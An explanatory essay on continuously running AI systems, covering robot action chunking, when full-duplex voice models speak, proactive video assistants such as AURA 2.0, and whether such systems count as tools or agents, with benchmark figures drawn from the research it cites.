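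The newest version, announced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), still pairs a reasoning model with one that generates movements. It runs on cloud servers, so commands still arrive with some latency, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

Some researchers use the fast model to choose between plans. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a slow VLA prepares several chunks in advance. When the robot has to act, a fast network adjusts them using the newest observation, and another picks the one with the highest predicted value.

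### One sentence, 1,500 commands

The request to put away the watering can is a standing instruction, meaning that someone gives it once and it governs many later actions. It resembles a query because it comes from a person and sets the task, but the software passes the same words to the model in every call. If the job takes 30 seconds and a call takes 250 milliseconds, the model runs about 120 times and the motors receive 1,500 sets of commands.

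The decision to end a task depends on a model's estimate. Along with motor commands, the original Helix outputs an estimate of how much of the task is complete, which the robot can use to decide when to move on. Such estimates can be wrong. Hansen and Xu tested how accurately their model could locate a moment in a video, such as the point at which someone should stop pouring coffee. It was off by 0.96 seconds on average, or 48 control steps at 50 a second. In another test, it correctly identified which fifth of a task the robot had reached 57.4% of the time.

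Each call also depends on the one before it, because RTC and VLASH both pass the unfinished part of the old chunk into the next call. If the software cleared its memory between calls, as a route planner could, the jerks between chunks would come back.

A person checking the robot's actions in advance could see only the current chunk, because the later ones don't exist yet. A chunk of 50 actions at 50 steps a second commits the robot to at most one second of motion. With a delay of 13 steps, only 37 actions remain when the chunk arrives, which take 0.74 seconds. Each action for the arm in LIBERO consists of seven numbers, so the person would have to read 259 numbers in that time. A program could check them quickly enough. Longer chunks would give a person more time, but an arm moving at half a metre a second could travel 1.5 metres during a three-second chunk planned from a single snapshot.

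## How does a live voice model decide when to speak?

The robots in the previous section receive each instruction as a finished sentence. People in conversation hesitate, correct themselves and carry on after a pause, so a voice system has to estimate from the sound when to reply.

### Making a query out of silence

In early voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, a spoken "wake word" started a chain of programs that transcribed the user's request, worked out an answer in text and read it aloud (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, *Moshi*, 2024). This works well for setting a timer, but few people would want to say "Alexa" before every sentence of a long conversation.

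Turn-based voice systems wait for the user to finish before they respond. Most of them rely on a voice activity detector, a small program that labels each short piece of sound, called a frame, as speech or silence. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Streaming Full-Duplex End-to-End Spoken Dialogue Systems*, write the usual rule as a formula. The user's turn number *k* ends at *T<sub>k</sub>*, the first moment at which the detector has counted *δ* silent frames in a row. The system then cuts this piece out of the recording:

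$$X_k = x_{T_{k-1}\,:\,T_k-\delta}$$

The system takes the audio from the end of the previous turn to the start of the silence and sends it to the model as the user's request. Suppose frames last 20 milliseconds and *δ* is 25, so half a second of silence ends a turn. A caller says "book a table for four", looks at her calendar for 0.6 seconds and adds "on Friday". By then the detector has already sent "book a table for four", so the model receives a usable query before the caller has finished her request.

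Developers can adjust the length of the silence. *Everything Counts* (2025) cites OpenAI's documentation for the software behind ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, which let developers set the length in milliseconds. The same detector stayed on while ChatGPT was talking, so a friendly "uh-huh" from the user could interrupt it.

No single waiting time works well for everyone. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,211 silences in Turkish video calls. The speaker had finished in 578 of them and continued in the other 633, typically after half a second. To interrupt at most one in ten of those 633 pauses, a system would have to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn. People in natural conversation take about 0.23 seconds on average to reply, according to a measurement over ten languages that Défossez and colleagues cite.

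Some systems also check whether the words so far form a complete utterance. Bayrak and colleagues trained a language model to estimate how likely this is and let the system answer early when the estimate was high. In a simulation, this shortened the 1.38-second wait by only about 0.1 seconds at the same rate of interruptions. People often pause after a complete clause and then add another, so the words alone can't show whether someone has finished speaking. The recordings cover just six speakers, and the numbers may differ in other languages, but any fixed timeout involves a trade-off between interrupting people and keeping them waiting.

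### Silence as an output

Moshi, which the French research lab Kyutai released in 2024, works in frames of 80 milliseconds and has no silence detector. In every frame, the model takes in the user's sound and produces its own, which may be speech or silence, so it is still running and producing output when it is quiet.

Language models read and write tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary such as pieces of words. *RetroThinker* (2026) describes how Moshi handles three streams of tokens: the user's sound, Moshi's own sound and the text of what Moshi is saying. In each frame, a large network predicts one text token, and a smaller network then predicts eight sound tokens to go with it. The text token can be part of a word or a filler that stands for no word. It is usually filler while the user is talking.

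Arora and colleagues describe models of this kind with the formula

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1},\, x_{1:t})$$

where *y<sub>t</sub>* is the model's sound in frame *t* and *x<sub>t</sub>* is the user's. The probability of each output depends on everything the model has produced so far and everything it has received up to that moment. The formula for a turn-based system multiplies over turns, which exist only because a detector has cut them out. This one multiplies over frames, so it needs no *T<sub>k</sub>*.

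At 80 milliseconds per frame, a ten-minute conversation contains 600 ÷ 0.08 = 7,500 frames. For each one, the model determines whether the next 80 milliseconds will contain speech, without a separate request from a person. If the user spoke 40 times in the same ten minutes, a turn-based system would process 40 requests.

This design lets Moshi respond in about 200 milliseconds. It can also talk at the same time as the user, as people do for 10 to 20% of their speaking time. But *Voice Agents* (2026) cautions that a system can produce two streams of sound without reliably managing whose turn it is to speak. Some developers use a separate controller for the timing and leave only the content to the main model. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with Moshi's.

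Other models use special tokens for the decision. Zhou, Ao and colleagues (2026), in *What Did I Just Say?*, built a model that works in steps of 40 milliseconds and produces a "wait" token when it should stay silent. If the user starts talking over it, the model keeps speaking for ten more steps, or 400 milliseconds, and then outputs either "stop" or "continue", depending on whether the user seems to be interrupting or just saying "uh-huh". Because "wait" tokens are so common, the researchers gave each one a tenth of the weight of an ordinary word in training. They gave each of the rare decisions about overlapping speech 50 times the weight of an ordinary word.

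Explicit tokens also give developers a simple way to adjust when a model speaks without retraining it. *AdaptDuplex* (Zhou, Shang and colleagues, 2026) makes certain decisions more or less likely by adjusting their scores during a conversation. For example, a language-tutoring model could wait longer for a hesitant beginner than for a fluent speaker.

Speech has a queue, much like a robot's actions. In many systems, the model generates text faster than a loudspeaker can play it, so several sentences may still be waiting when the user interrupts. *What Did I Just Say?* describes a simple test in which researchers told commercial voice systems to count from 1 to 30, interrupted them and asked what number they had reached. None was reliably right, and one, Doubao-Realtime, sometimes answered 30 long before reaching it. Feeding the played audio back into the researchers' own model raised its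 accuracy on a larger test of this kind from 7.8% to 73%, but that model handled ordinary interruptions worse than a version without the feedback.

### Three thousand requests in ten minutes

In May 2026, the American company Thinking Machines Lab announced a model that takes in sound, video and text and replies in speech or text. The company's *Interaction Models* describes how the model alternates between processing 200 milliseconds of input and generating 200 milliseconds of output. The blogger Goedecke explains that a language model can't read and write at the same time, but it can switch between them so quickly that the conversation seems continuous.

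The user's device sends each 200-millisecond slice to the server as a separate request, so ten minutes of conversation produce 3,000 requests. A timer triggers them whether the user is speaking, thinking or out of the room. They are therefore calls to the server rather than queries from the user, even though they make the system look like a query-driven tool.

Each slice of sound lasts a fifth of a second, which is too short for many words, so the model couldn't interpret it if the server cleared its memory after every request. The company therefore built what it calls streaming sessions, in which the server adds each slice to a growing sequence that stays in its graphics processor's memory. This also avoids setting up that memory again five times a second.

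By the company's own measurements, the model starts its reply 0.40 seconds after the user finishes, compared with 0.57 seconds for Google's fastest live model and 1.18 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 at its lowest reasoning setting. It scored 77.8 on a benchmark of interruptions, background speech and similar situations, where the best competitor scored 54.3. On a test of how well voice models follow instructions over several turns, it scored 43.4%, while GPT-realtime-2.0 scored 48.5% when allowed to reason at length.

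Thinking Machines Lab also wrote two tests in which the model has to follow a standing instruction and choose when to speak, without a pause from the user to prompt it. In TimeSpeak, a user might ask for a reminder to breathe in and out every four seconds. In CueSpeak, a user might ask for the right word whenever they slip into another language, and the model has to supply it while they are still talking. An answer counts as correct only if both its meaning and its timing are right. The company says existing commercial models stay silent or give wrong answers on tasks like these, but it designed the tests itself.

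OpenAI switched ChatGPT to a full-duplex model in July. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says the new model can choose "many times per second" whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool, but doesn't give an exact number. OpenAI reports that people strongly preferred it to the old turn-based mode in conversations of five to ten minutes. When OpenAI released the model to other developers in September, it quoted Speak, a language-learning company, whose early tests found that the model interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems did.

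The developers' version still offers turn detection for software built around separate turns, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). A company can therefore run a full-duplex model and still divide the conversation into something like queries.

### A query between two models

A model that has to answer several times a second can't be very large or think for long. Thinking Machines Lab says its bigger models are currently too slow for live conversation. Both companies therefore pair the voice model with a slower one that works in the background. GPT-Live launched with GPT-5.5 in this role, and developers can now connect it to GPT-6 Astra or to another company's model.

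Suppose a user asks which trains still run tonight. The voice model says it will check and passes the task to the background model, which searches the web. Meanwhile, the user can mention that she has a bicycle, and the voice model can reply. When the result arrives, the voice model works it into the conversation. *DuplexOmni* (2026) describes a similar division between an "interaction layer" and a "thinking layer".

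This differs from the fast and slow networks in Figure's robots, where the slow network runs all the time. GPT-5.5 runs only when the voice model hands it a task. The hand-over is much like a query because it starts the work and sets the task, and the work ends with an answer. Thinking Machines Lab says that its voice model sends the full conversation rather than "a standalone query", so the background model can use details such as the bicycle.

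A short example program from OpenAI shows developers how to connect GPT-Live to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends Codex the conversation so far, with an instruction to answer the latest question in two short spoken sentences. It restricts Codex to reading files and sets its approval policy to "never", so Codex doesn't stop to ask for permission. Codex's answer then goes straight to the voice model.

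The user doesn't write this request and may not know it exists. She first learns the answer when she hears it, although the models exchange it as text that another program could check. The voice model is in a similar position to Tallinn's "master" program, except that it mostly speaks the answers instead of carrying them out.

Errors in timing may matter more as people use voice for more than conversation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations*, reports that OpenAI brought GPT-Live to desktop computers two weeks after its launch, so that users could talk through a task and have the AI complete it. A turn-based system that mistook a pause for the end of a request would waste a few seconds of talk, but if a voice model hands over a task too early, a second model may start working on half an instruction.

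### What prompts these models to speak?

A full-duplex model can start talking in any frame, so it could give an unprompted warning to a user who is about to do something dangerous. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing models do this.

The researchers wrote 40 English monologues on everyday topics, each about 50 seconds long, and had synthetic voices read them. Each monologue had ten versions that differed in a single passage. In the neutral version, that passage didn't call for a response. In three others, the speaker asked the model a direct question, made the same request as a statement, or asked a rhetorical question. In four more, the speaker struggled to find a word, repeated a sentence, attributed a false claim to an authority, or mentioned an imminent dangerous action. In the last two, the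 speaker said "that's all from me" but kept talking, or fell silent for 1.5 seconds.

Apart from that silence, the researchers shortened every gap between words to at most 0.12 seconds, so that ordinary pauses wouldn't prompt the model to speak. They counted a response if the model started speaking within four seconds of the passage and said at least four words. They tested seven configurations from five families of models and ran each version at least five times on each configuration. The table gives the share of trials with a response for six of the seven.

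| Model | Neutral | Direct question | False claim | Hazard | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 7% | 15% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| PersonaPlex | 10% | 34% | 7% | 16% | 83% |
| PersonaPlex, retrained | 1% | 21% | 2% | 4% | 56% |
| VoiceChat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 42% | 35% | 41% | 42% | 68% |

The remaining configuration, a retrained Moshi, responded to 15% of direct questions, 18% of silences, 1% of false claims and 1% of hazards. Raon-SpeechChat talked so much that its replies had little to do with the passage. Across all seven configurations, a false claim, a repeated sentence or a hazard moved the response rate at most 6 percentage points from neutral.

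Rhetorical questions had almost no effect on Moshi and PersonaPlex, so the form of a question wasn't enough to prompt a response. "That's all from me" also had little effect when the speaker kept talking. The models responded mainly to a question meant for them or to an actual pause, which together come close to a query.

To check whether the models had come close to objecting, Peng and colleagues measured how likely Moshi and PersonaPlex were to produce a word instead of filler in each frame. In the two seconds after a direct question, this probability rose by 13 percentage points in Moshi and 7 in PersonaPlex. After a false claim, it fell by 3 points in Moshi and 2 in PersonaPlex.

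Giving the models a standing instruction to interrupt also had almost no effect on when they spoke. In some trials, the speaker began by saying "if I say anything that is wrong, please just interrupt me straight away". Moshi then spoke after 8% of false claims and 11% of neutral passages, and PersonaPlex after 10% and 9%. A similar instruction about dangerous actions raised both models' response to hazards by only 1 percentage point over neutral passages.

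People don't often break into someone else's story to correct a fact, and the experiment had no human listeners for comparison, so the models' failure to interrupt may only reflect ordinary politeness. In a separate test, Peng and colleagues left ten seconds of silence after the passage to give the model time to respond. PersonaPlex then spoke in nearly every trial, and Moshi spoke in 41% of trials with a false claim and 48% of those with a hazard. But only 14% of Moshi's replies to false claims, and 15% of PersonaPlex's, questioned or corrected the claim. Among replies to hazards, 4% of Moshi's and 7% of PersonaPlex's contained a warning. Most of the other replies carried on with the topic.

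Another AI model judged these replies, so the percentages may be a little off, but it seems unlikely to have missed frequent warnings. It isn't clear whether the models fail to detect the danger or detect it and don't mention it. Avoiding interruption can't explain the lack of warnings, because the speaker had already stopped talking.

Peng and colleagues tested smaller, openly available systems, not GPT-Live or Thinking Machines Lab's model. Those two may do better, since their makers advertise better timing and both can draw on much stronger models in the background. The results still show that a model that can speak at any moment won't necessarily speak when it matters.

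Training data may partly limit when a live voice model speaks. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) finds that many systems could in principle listen and speak in more varied ways, but that the kinds of interaction in their training and tests limit them. A model trained mostly on recordings of people answering questions has few examples of someone shouting an unprompted warning such as "don't touch that".

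Models can also speak too readily. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (2026) scores their timing by what the other speaker was trying to do. The best model scored 0.47, and people scored 0.86. All the models tended to reply quickly whatever the speaker intended, but they rarely came in early where people would help finish a sentence. This fits the responses to silence in the table, because a model can reply too soon when someone pauses to think and still miss a hazard.

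### Longer conversations

Most of these tests last a minute or less, but a continuous assistant might run for hours. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four openly available models, each in 90 conversations of up to ten minutes with a simulated user. If a model didn't reply in time, the simulated user rephrased the question, and the session ended after three failures in a row.

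All four models got worse, but in different ways. Moshi failed to reply in time to 12.7% of turns in the eighth minute and 70.2% in the ninth, and 96.7% of its sessions ended before the ten-minute mark. PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat usually kept talking but stopped making sense. Their conversation quality, rated from 1 to 5, fell from 4.90 in the first minute to 1.08 in the last for PersonaPlex, and from 4.62 to 1.03 for Raon-SpeechChat. By then, the models' speech hardly matched the text they had generated, with error rates of about 98%.

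MiniCPM-o 4.5 still gave sensible answers when it responded. But its response time rose from 0.39 seconds in the first minute to 1.89 seconds in the ninth, and two thirds of its sessions ended early.

The growing history of the conversation may explain part of the decline in the test, but not all of it, because PersonaPlex keeps only the last four minutes and still got steadily worse. A longer history also slows the computation. On the graphics processor that Kim and colleagues used, Raon-SpeechChat's main network needed about 29 milliseconds per frame after one minute and 105 after twenty. A frame lasts only 80 milliseconds, so by then the model would fall behind the conversation. The slowdown can't explain the decline, though, because the test's simulated clock ignored computing time.

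Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by training each model to behave in a long conversation as it did in short ones. They generated the training examples in segments of about two minutes, restarting the model with a written summary before each new segment. They also changed the model's memory to keep roughly the last ten seconds in full and compress each earlier second into a single token. With both changes, PersonaPlex's quality score in the last two minutes of a ten-minute session rose from 1.29 to 3.84, and was still 3.53 at the end of a 20-minute session. MiniCPM-o 4.5 benefited less, and about three quarters of its 20-minute sessions still ended early.

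Compressing the memory makes the model worse at recalling facts, though. When Kim and colleagues told the original MiniCPM-o 4.5 a fact and asked about it up to ten minutes later, it answered correctly at least 85% of the time. A version with compressed memory that they had tuned for stability answered correctly only 29% to 36% of the time. A caller who mentions a nut allergy at the start of a long restaurant booking might therefore have a more coherent conversation with the second version, but may need to mention the allergy again.

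## When a model watching video speaks unasked, whose request is it acting on?

A live voice model mostly waits for a question or a pause, but a model watching video can respond to something in the video long after anyone last spoke.

Suppose a camera on a kitchen shelf sends video to such a model while a woman cooks pasta. She asks, "Is the water boiling?" and the model says, "Not yet." She says, "Tell me when it boils," and goes to lay the table. Eight minutes later the model calls out that the water is boiling, then adds that her tea towel is touching the hob.

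"Not yet" answers an ordinary query. The announcement about the water carries out a standing instruction that the woman gave earlier, and the model makes it when it sees bubbles. The remark about the tea towel may well be the most useful thing the model says all evening, but nobody asked for it.

### Silence or speech, second by second

The software can produce all of these in the same way. *Beyond Answering* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes AURA 2.0, a model from Huawei Research and two Hong Kong universities that receives video in one-second pieces. At each step, the model has the last 30 seconds of video, written summaries of earlier events, the conversation so far and any new message from the user, though there usually isn't one. Its first token marks either silence or a response. Silence ends the call at once. After a response marker, the model writes a sentence for a speech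 program to read aloud or calls an outside tool such as a web search. In the eight minutes before the water boils, the model runs 480 times, and all but the last call should end in silence.

Other developers use different signals. The model in *MMDuet2* (2025) writes "NO REPLY" when it has no answer to give. Yan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Proact-VL*, built a companion for video games that computes a probability *p<sub>t</sub>* at each second *t* and speaks if

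$$p_t \ge \tau$$

where *τ* is a fixed threshold. They used 0.3 in their main tests and 0.5 in others. Lowering the threshold makes the companion more talkative. The Chinese app Doubao has a video-call feature that sends a background request every few seconds, according to *JoyAI VL Interaction*, a technical report on a rival model.

Silence is the correct response in most of the training examples, as it was for the voice model with "wait" tokens. The figures for AURA 2.0's three stages of training were 96.3%, 94.9% and 96.7%, so a model that never spoke would be right about 19 times out of 20. In *BLIP-Live*, Ranasinghe, Zhou and colleagues (2026) normally leave much of the repetitive silence out of the training calculation. When they kept it in, their model stopped speaking altogether and scored zero.

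AURA 2.0's developers dealt with this by changing the error that training tries to reduce. The part that concerns silence and speech is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}(1-p_i)^2\,\ell_i + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}(1-p_i)^2\,\ell_i\right)$$

Here *S* is the set of steps where the model should be silent, *R* is the set where it should respond, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability it gave to the right choice, and *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* = −log *p<sub>i</sub>*. The formula averages over the two sets separately, so in a batch with 96 silences and four responses, each response starts with 24 times the weight of each silence. The factor (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)² then reduces the weight of easy cases. It is 0.01 when the model gave the right choice a probability of 90% and 0.25 when it gave it 50%.

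Water also keeps boiling after the model announces it, and a model that checks the video afresh each second may announce it again. Ranasinghe and colleagues therefore trained their models to choose among silence, response and "hold", which means that the event is still going on but the user already knows. The user hears nothing when the model chooses silence or hold. Without the hold option, one model's responses to a set of web videos rose from 978 to 2,840, and the share that repeated earlier content rose from 15% to 65%.

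### How well do models carry out "tell me when"?

Many commercial voice systems can't speak up in response to what they see, because they use sound alone to detect when it is their turn. Someone who asks such a system to count push-ups may hear "Sure thing!" and then nothing, because no one speaks to prompt each count. In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab adapted three collections of videos to test this ability.

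In the counting test, a voice asks the model to count repetitions of an exercise aloud. The model passes if the last number it says after the second-to-last repetition is within one of the true count. In the question test, the voice asks a question and tells the model to stay quiet until something in the video answers it. The score depends on both the answer and its timing. A model that never speaks gets 25 out of 100. In the start/stop test, the model must say "start" when a person begins an action and "stop" when they finish. The score is the overlap between the marked and true intervals, divided by the total time they cover. If the action lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model marks 12 to 22, the overlap is 8 seconds out of 12, or 0.67.

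The company says no existing model could "meaningfully perform any of these tasks". That is probably fair for the commercial voice systems it tried, but much of the failure may come from the software around the models. The question test uses videos from the *ProactiveVideoQA* benchmark (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2025). *SimplePro* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary vision-language model, with no extra training, on the original, text-based version of that benchmark. It called the model once a second with recent images, the model's earlier answers and some written rules. The model averaged 52 on the same 100-point scale.

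Under the rules, some questions need one answer and others need a report of every occurrence, preparations for an event don't count as the event, an event that continues isn't a new one, and the model may correct itself. Replacing MMDuet2's shorter prompt with these rules raised the model's score on another benchmark, OVO-Bench, from 16 to 35 out of 100, so a few written sentences can greatly change when a model speaks.

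Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IPIBench*, tested whether models can follow standing instructions and change or drop them when users change their minds, using 3,738 test items from 1,831 videos. In the timing test, the researchers ran each model once a second from four seconds before an event to four seconds after it, and the first response had to come within one second of the event. A model that picked one of those nine moments at random would succeed a third of the time. In the other tests in the table, a model had to get every required response right.

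| System | Single event | Repeated events | Cancelled instruction | Changed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 9% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 18% | 19% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a helper program | 56% | 28% | 52% | 35% |

Gemini 3 Pro usually spoke too soon, and 93% of its timing errors were early. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a much smaller model, 92% were late. In the kitchen, Gemini might announce boiling at the first few bubbles, and LLaVA when the pan was already boiling over. These results date from May, and newer models may do better.

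The helper program keeps a list of active instructions outside the model and deletes each one when the user cancels it. It also checks whether the picture has changed enough to justify a response. The list matters most for cancellation. In a version built on a smaller model, removing the list cut the success rate for cancelling from 45% to 4%.

### Late answers and needless ones

A model can avoid being late by talking constantly, and the usual score for ProactiveVideoQA, called PAUC, does little to discourage it. PAUC rewards correct answers and can give extra credit for early ones, but it ignores repetition and anything the model says when no answer is due. Ranasinghe and colleagues combined it with a measure of restraint:

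$$\text{PAUC-F} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*R* is the PAUC score and *P* is the share of responses that add something useful. Suppose a video calls for 100 answers and a model gives only one, which is perfect. Its PAUC is 0.26 and its PAUC-F is 0.41. If it also makes ten pointless remarks at other times, its PAUC stays the same but its PAUC-F falls to 0.13.

The researchers then tuned one version of their software for each score. On first-person videos, the version tuned for PAUC scored 67 on PAUC and the other scored 38. But the first version spoke 48 times for every answer that was due, while the second spoke 0.8 times. Ten people compared samples of the two and preferred the quieter version 97% of the time. People probably answer less often than AURA 2.0, which may explain why they score only 39 on PAUC for web videos while it scores 59.

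Ranasinghe and colleagues' best model averaged 49 on PAUC-F, against 34 for MMDuet2 and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AURA 2.0 errs towards silence on questions where it has to wait for the answer. On PhoStream, a benchmark of phone videos, it spoke too early on only 1.3% of these questions, compared with 95% for JoyAI-VL-Interaction, but it never responded to 24% of them. That miss rate is a nuisance when someone wants to know that a pan is boiling, but it makes such a model too unreliable to watch hot oil.

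### AURA 2.0 and the tea towel

All these tests begin with a request. Li, Guan and colleagues argue that most earlier video systems remain "query-driven" because the user supplies a question or something to watch for, and the model mainly decides when to answer. Their term covers even an announcement that comes eight minutes after the request. They say that, to their knowledge, no existing model had been trained to start open-ended conversations without a prior request. AURA 2.0 is their attempt to train one, and they call the ability model-initiated conversation.

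In the software, an unrequested remark looks exactly like a delayed answer. In both cases, the user's text for that second is empty and the model produces a response marker followed by a sentence. The only way to tell them apart is to check whether the conversation contains a request that the model hasn't yet fulfilled.

The developers needed examples of good moments to speak, and another AI model wrote them. For each video, it produced any number of openings, or none, each with a time and a short message. The message could point out a detail, give a warning, explain something or suggest an activity, but it could rely only on what the video had shown by then. The model also used any earlier dialogue to find topics that interested the user and to avoid repetition. In their prompt, the developers encouraged useful contributions and discouraged unsupported claims and needless interruptions.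 AI models then checked the openings against the video, including the five seconds after each proposed remark.

These examples made up 11.8% of the training samples, and most of the rest were requested answers. In the last stage, the developers added examples in which the model should stay silent because an event was irrelevant or a remark would be repetitive. They also combined unrequested remarks with tool calls, so the model can look something up without being asked.

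An AI model's judgement of when to speak may be unreliable. For BLIP-Live, people reviewed 893,562 responses that a model had proposed for standing instructions. They deleted 41%, edited 12% and added many new ones. Yet training on the corrected examples raised the PAUC-F score on web videos only from 54.8 to 56.5, so the errors may not have done much harm. Unrequested remarks are harder to correct because reviewers have no question to check them against.

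### Twenty-five videos

Li, Guan and colleagues tested AURA 2.0's unrequested remarks in two ways on 25 videos of their own. In the first test, the model received a short earlier conversation in which the user had mentioned a need or worry but left no request open. A person had marked one period in each video when a remark would be relevant. AURA 2.0 spoke during 20 of the 25 periods, and another AI model, GPT-4o, rated those remarks 4.10 out of 5 on average.

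In one video, the user had said she wanted to get home early but traffic seemed heavy, and the assistant had told her to watch out for big trucks. After 66 seconds of driving, AURA 2.0 warned her about a large Amazon truck ahead. Twelve seconds later, it advised her to keep a steady speed and a safe distance. She had asked for neither message, but her worry about the traffic gave the model a topic.

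The second test had no earlier conversation. AURA 2.0 spoke in 24 of the 25 videos and made 173 remarks. GPT-4o rated 93 of them good, 65 neutral and 15 bad, where "bad" meant a basic factual error, pointless repetition or harmful content. The typical rate was 3.5 remarks a minute. At that rate and quality, the model would make 210 remarks during an hour of cooking, and nearly 100 would be of limited value or worse.

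Two people reviewed all of GPT-4o's ratings and found none unreasonable. But the tests barely measured the model's restraint. In the first, remarks outside the marked periods didn't affect the quality rating. In the second, staying silent for a whole video always scored zero. The researchers did report how often the model spoke, which helps, but they gave no results for people or for any rival model.

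### Is it really the first?

The answer depends on what counts as a request. *ViSpeak* (2025) describes a model that should greet a user who waves at it. The model speaks first, but waving at a machine is a fairly clear request for attention.

Proact-VL is a harder case for the claim. It comments on video games second by second, with or without a question from the user. Its developers used recordings of human commentators to determine when it should speak. But someone who switches on a commentator presumably wants commentary and already knows what it will be about. The subject is less predictable with AURA 2.0, which may talk about a truck, a tea towel or a nice view.

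Li, Guan and colleagues also say that two other rivals, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and SeedRealtime, offer proactive reminders or suggestions. Their comparison table marks MiniCPM-o 4.5 and four other models as lacking model-initiated conversation, but a cross means only that they found no evidence of it. AURA 2.0 may therefore plausibly be the first video model trained specifically to start conversations on any topic. It is unclear whether it is the first that can do so, particularly since written rules alone so strongly affect when an ordinary model speaks.

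### Initiative or a general instruction?

On one reading, the model speaks on its own initiative. Nobody at Huawei knew about the tea towel. No person wrote the warning or chose when to give it, and the same model might have said nothing if the woman had already mentioned the towel. This reading explains why the developers can't list the model's remarks in advance and have to test it on new videos to find out what it will say.

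On the other reading, the model follows a general instruction from its developers, roughly "say something useful when you see the chance, but don't interrupt without a reason". The developers gave a similar instruction to the model that wrote AURA 2.0's training examples. Unlike the idea that the model acts on its own initiative, this reading explains why the remarks tend to be warnings, explanations and suggestions, and why the model speaks a few times a minute instead of constantly.

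Developers can also set how much a model talks. Proact-VL's training includes the term

$$(\mathbb{E}[p_t]-\mathbb{E}[y_t])^2$$

which grows as the model's average probability of speaking moves away from the share of seconds in which human commentators spoke. For standing instructions, Ranasinghe and colleagues trained the same base model in the same way on three sets of examples. Its average PAUC-F score was 19 with MMDuet2's examples, 45 with those from another system and 49 with their own. When a model speaks therefore depends heavily on the examples its developers choose.

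This second reading can explain too much. If training data counts as an instruction, then developers requested every answer their trained models give, including "not yet". A standing instruction such as "tell me when it boils" names an event, and the user knows she gave it and can cancel it. "Say something useful" names no event and never ends, and the user may not know that anyone gave it.

The two readings are compatible, just as a shop assistant whose manager says "help people who look lost" still has to notice the lost customer. But the second better explains whose request the model is acting on. If anyone requested the remark about the tea towel, the developers did, long beforehand and without knowing whose kitchen it would be, though the model chose the particular remark.

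The woman can still ignore the remark, but she has no request to judge it by. If the model says the water is boiling, she can look in the pan to see whether it did what she asked. Li, Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the value of unrequested remarks depends on each person's taste in topics, timing and frequency. The model's silence is also hard to interpret. It may mean that the towel is safe, that the model missed it, or that the scene resembled the many training examples in which silence was correct.

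She also has no task to cancel, so she would have to give a new instruction, such as "only speak when I ask you something", and hope the model followed it. On IPIBench, AURA 2.0 handled cancelled instructions correctly 38% of the time.

She also can't see what the developers asked for. They asked for useful remarks in their prompt for AURA 2.0, but the same method could train a model to recommend a particular brand of pasta sauce at a suitable moment, and it would sound to her like a friendly suggestion.

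## Are continuously running systems tools or agents?

The woman hadn't asked for AURA 2.0's remark about the tea towel, but it was only words, and she could ignore it. A thermostat moves a valve without showing anyone its decision first, yet hardly anybody worries about it. Whether either is a tool depends on the definition. Writers on AI safety have used at least six criteria, which often give different answers for systems that run continuously.

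### Six criteria

The simplest criterion is what activates the system. Some defenders of tool AI describe a tool as a program that always waits and does nothing by default. A chatbot meets this condition between messages, but a thermostat never does. The difference in the software can be tiny. Li and colleagues describe how AURA 2.0's server starts a turn when the user says something or when a new second of video arrives, and processes both as a single request.

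By Karnofsky's own criterion, a tool displays its result and an agent carries it out. Some of his readers replied in 2012 that robot cars would clearly be agents, because the passenger names a place and the car takes her there. They didn't expect cars that only drove people around to be much of a threat.

Even Google Maps is a less clear example of a tool than it seems. The essayist Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that so many drivers follow its directions that it changes the traffic it measures. Google presumably also tests different versions on its users to increase how much they use it, so Gwern suggests that Google Maps might be a "secret agent". One trip has almost no effect on the roads, but the combined effect can be large. Still, each driver can reject a route before taking it, while nobody can reject a lane-keeping system's steering corrections before it makes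 them.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, uses a third criterion, breadth. He separates autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (competence at mental work). He wants to stop the development of AI that combines all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Other systems can be "Tool AI" if people can control them well enough for their level of ability. In a later chapter, *Engineering the future*, he counts an auction-bidding bot among the least problematic systems because it is autonomous but neither general nor highly capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier. He doesn't claim that tools are safe, and gives chainsaws as an example of a dangerous one. For autonomous systems, he also wants a guaranteed limit on what they can do, with a justified numerical estimate of how likely that limit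 is to fail.

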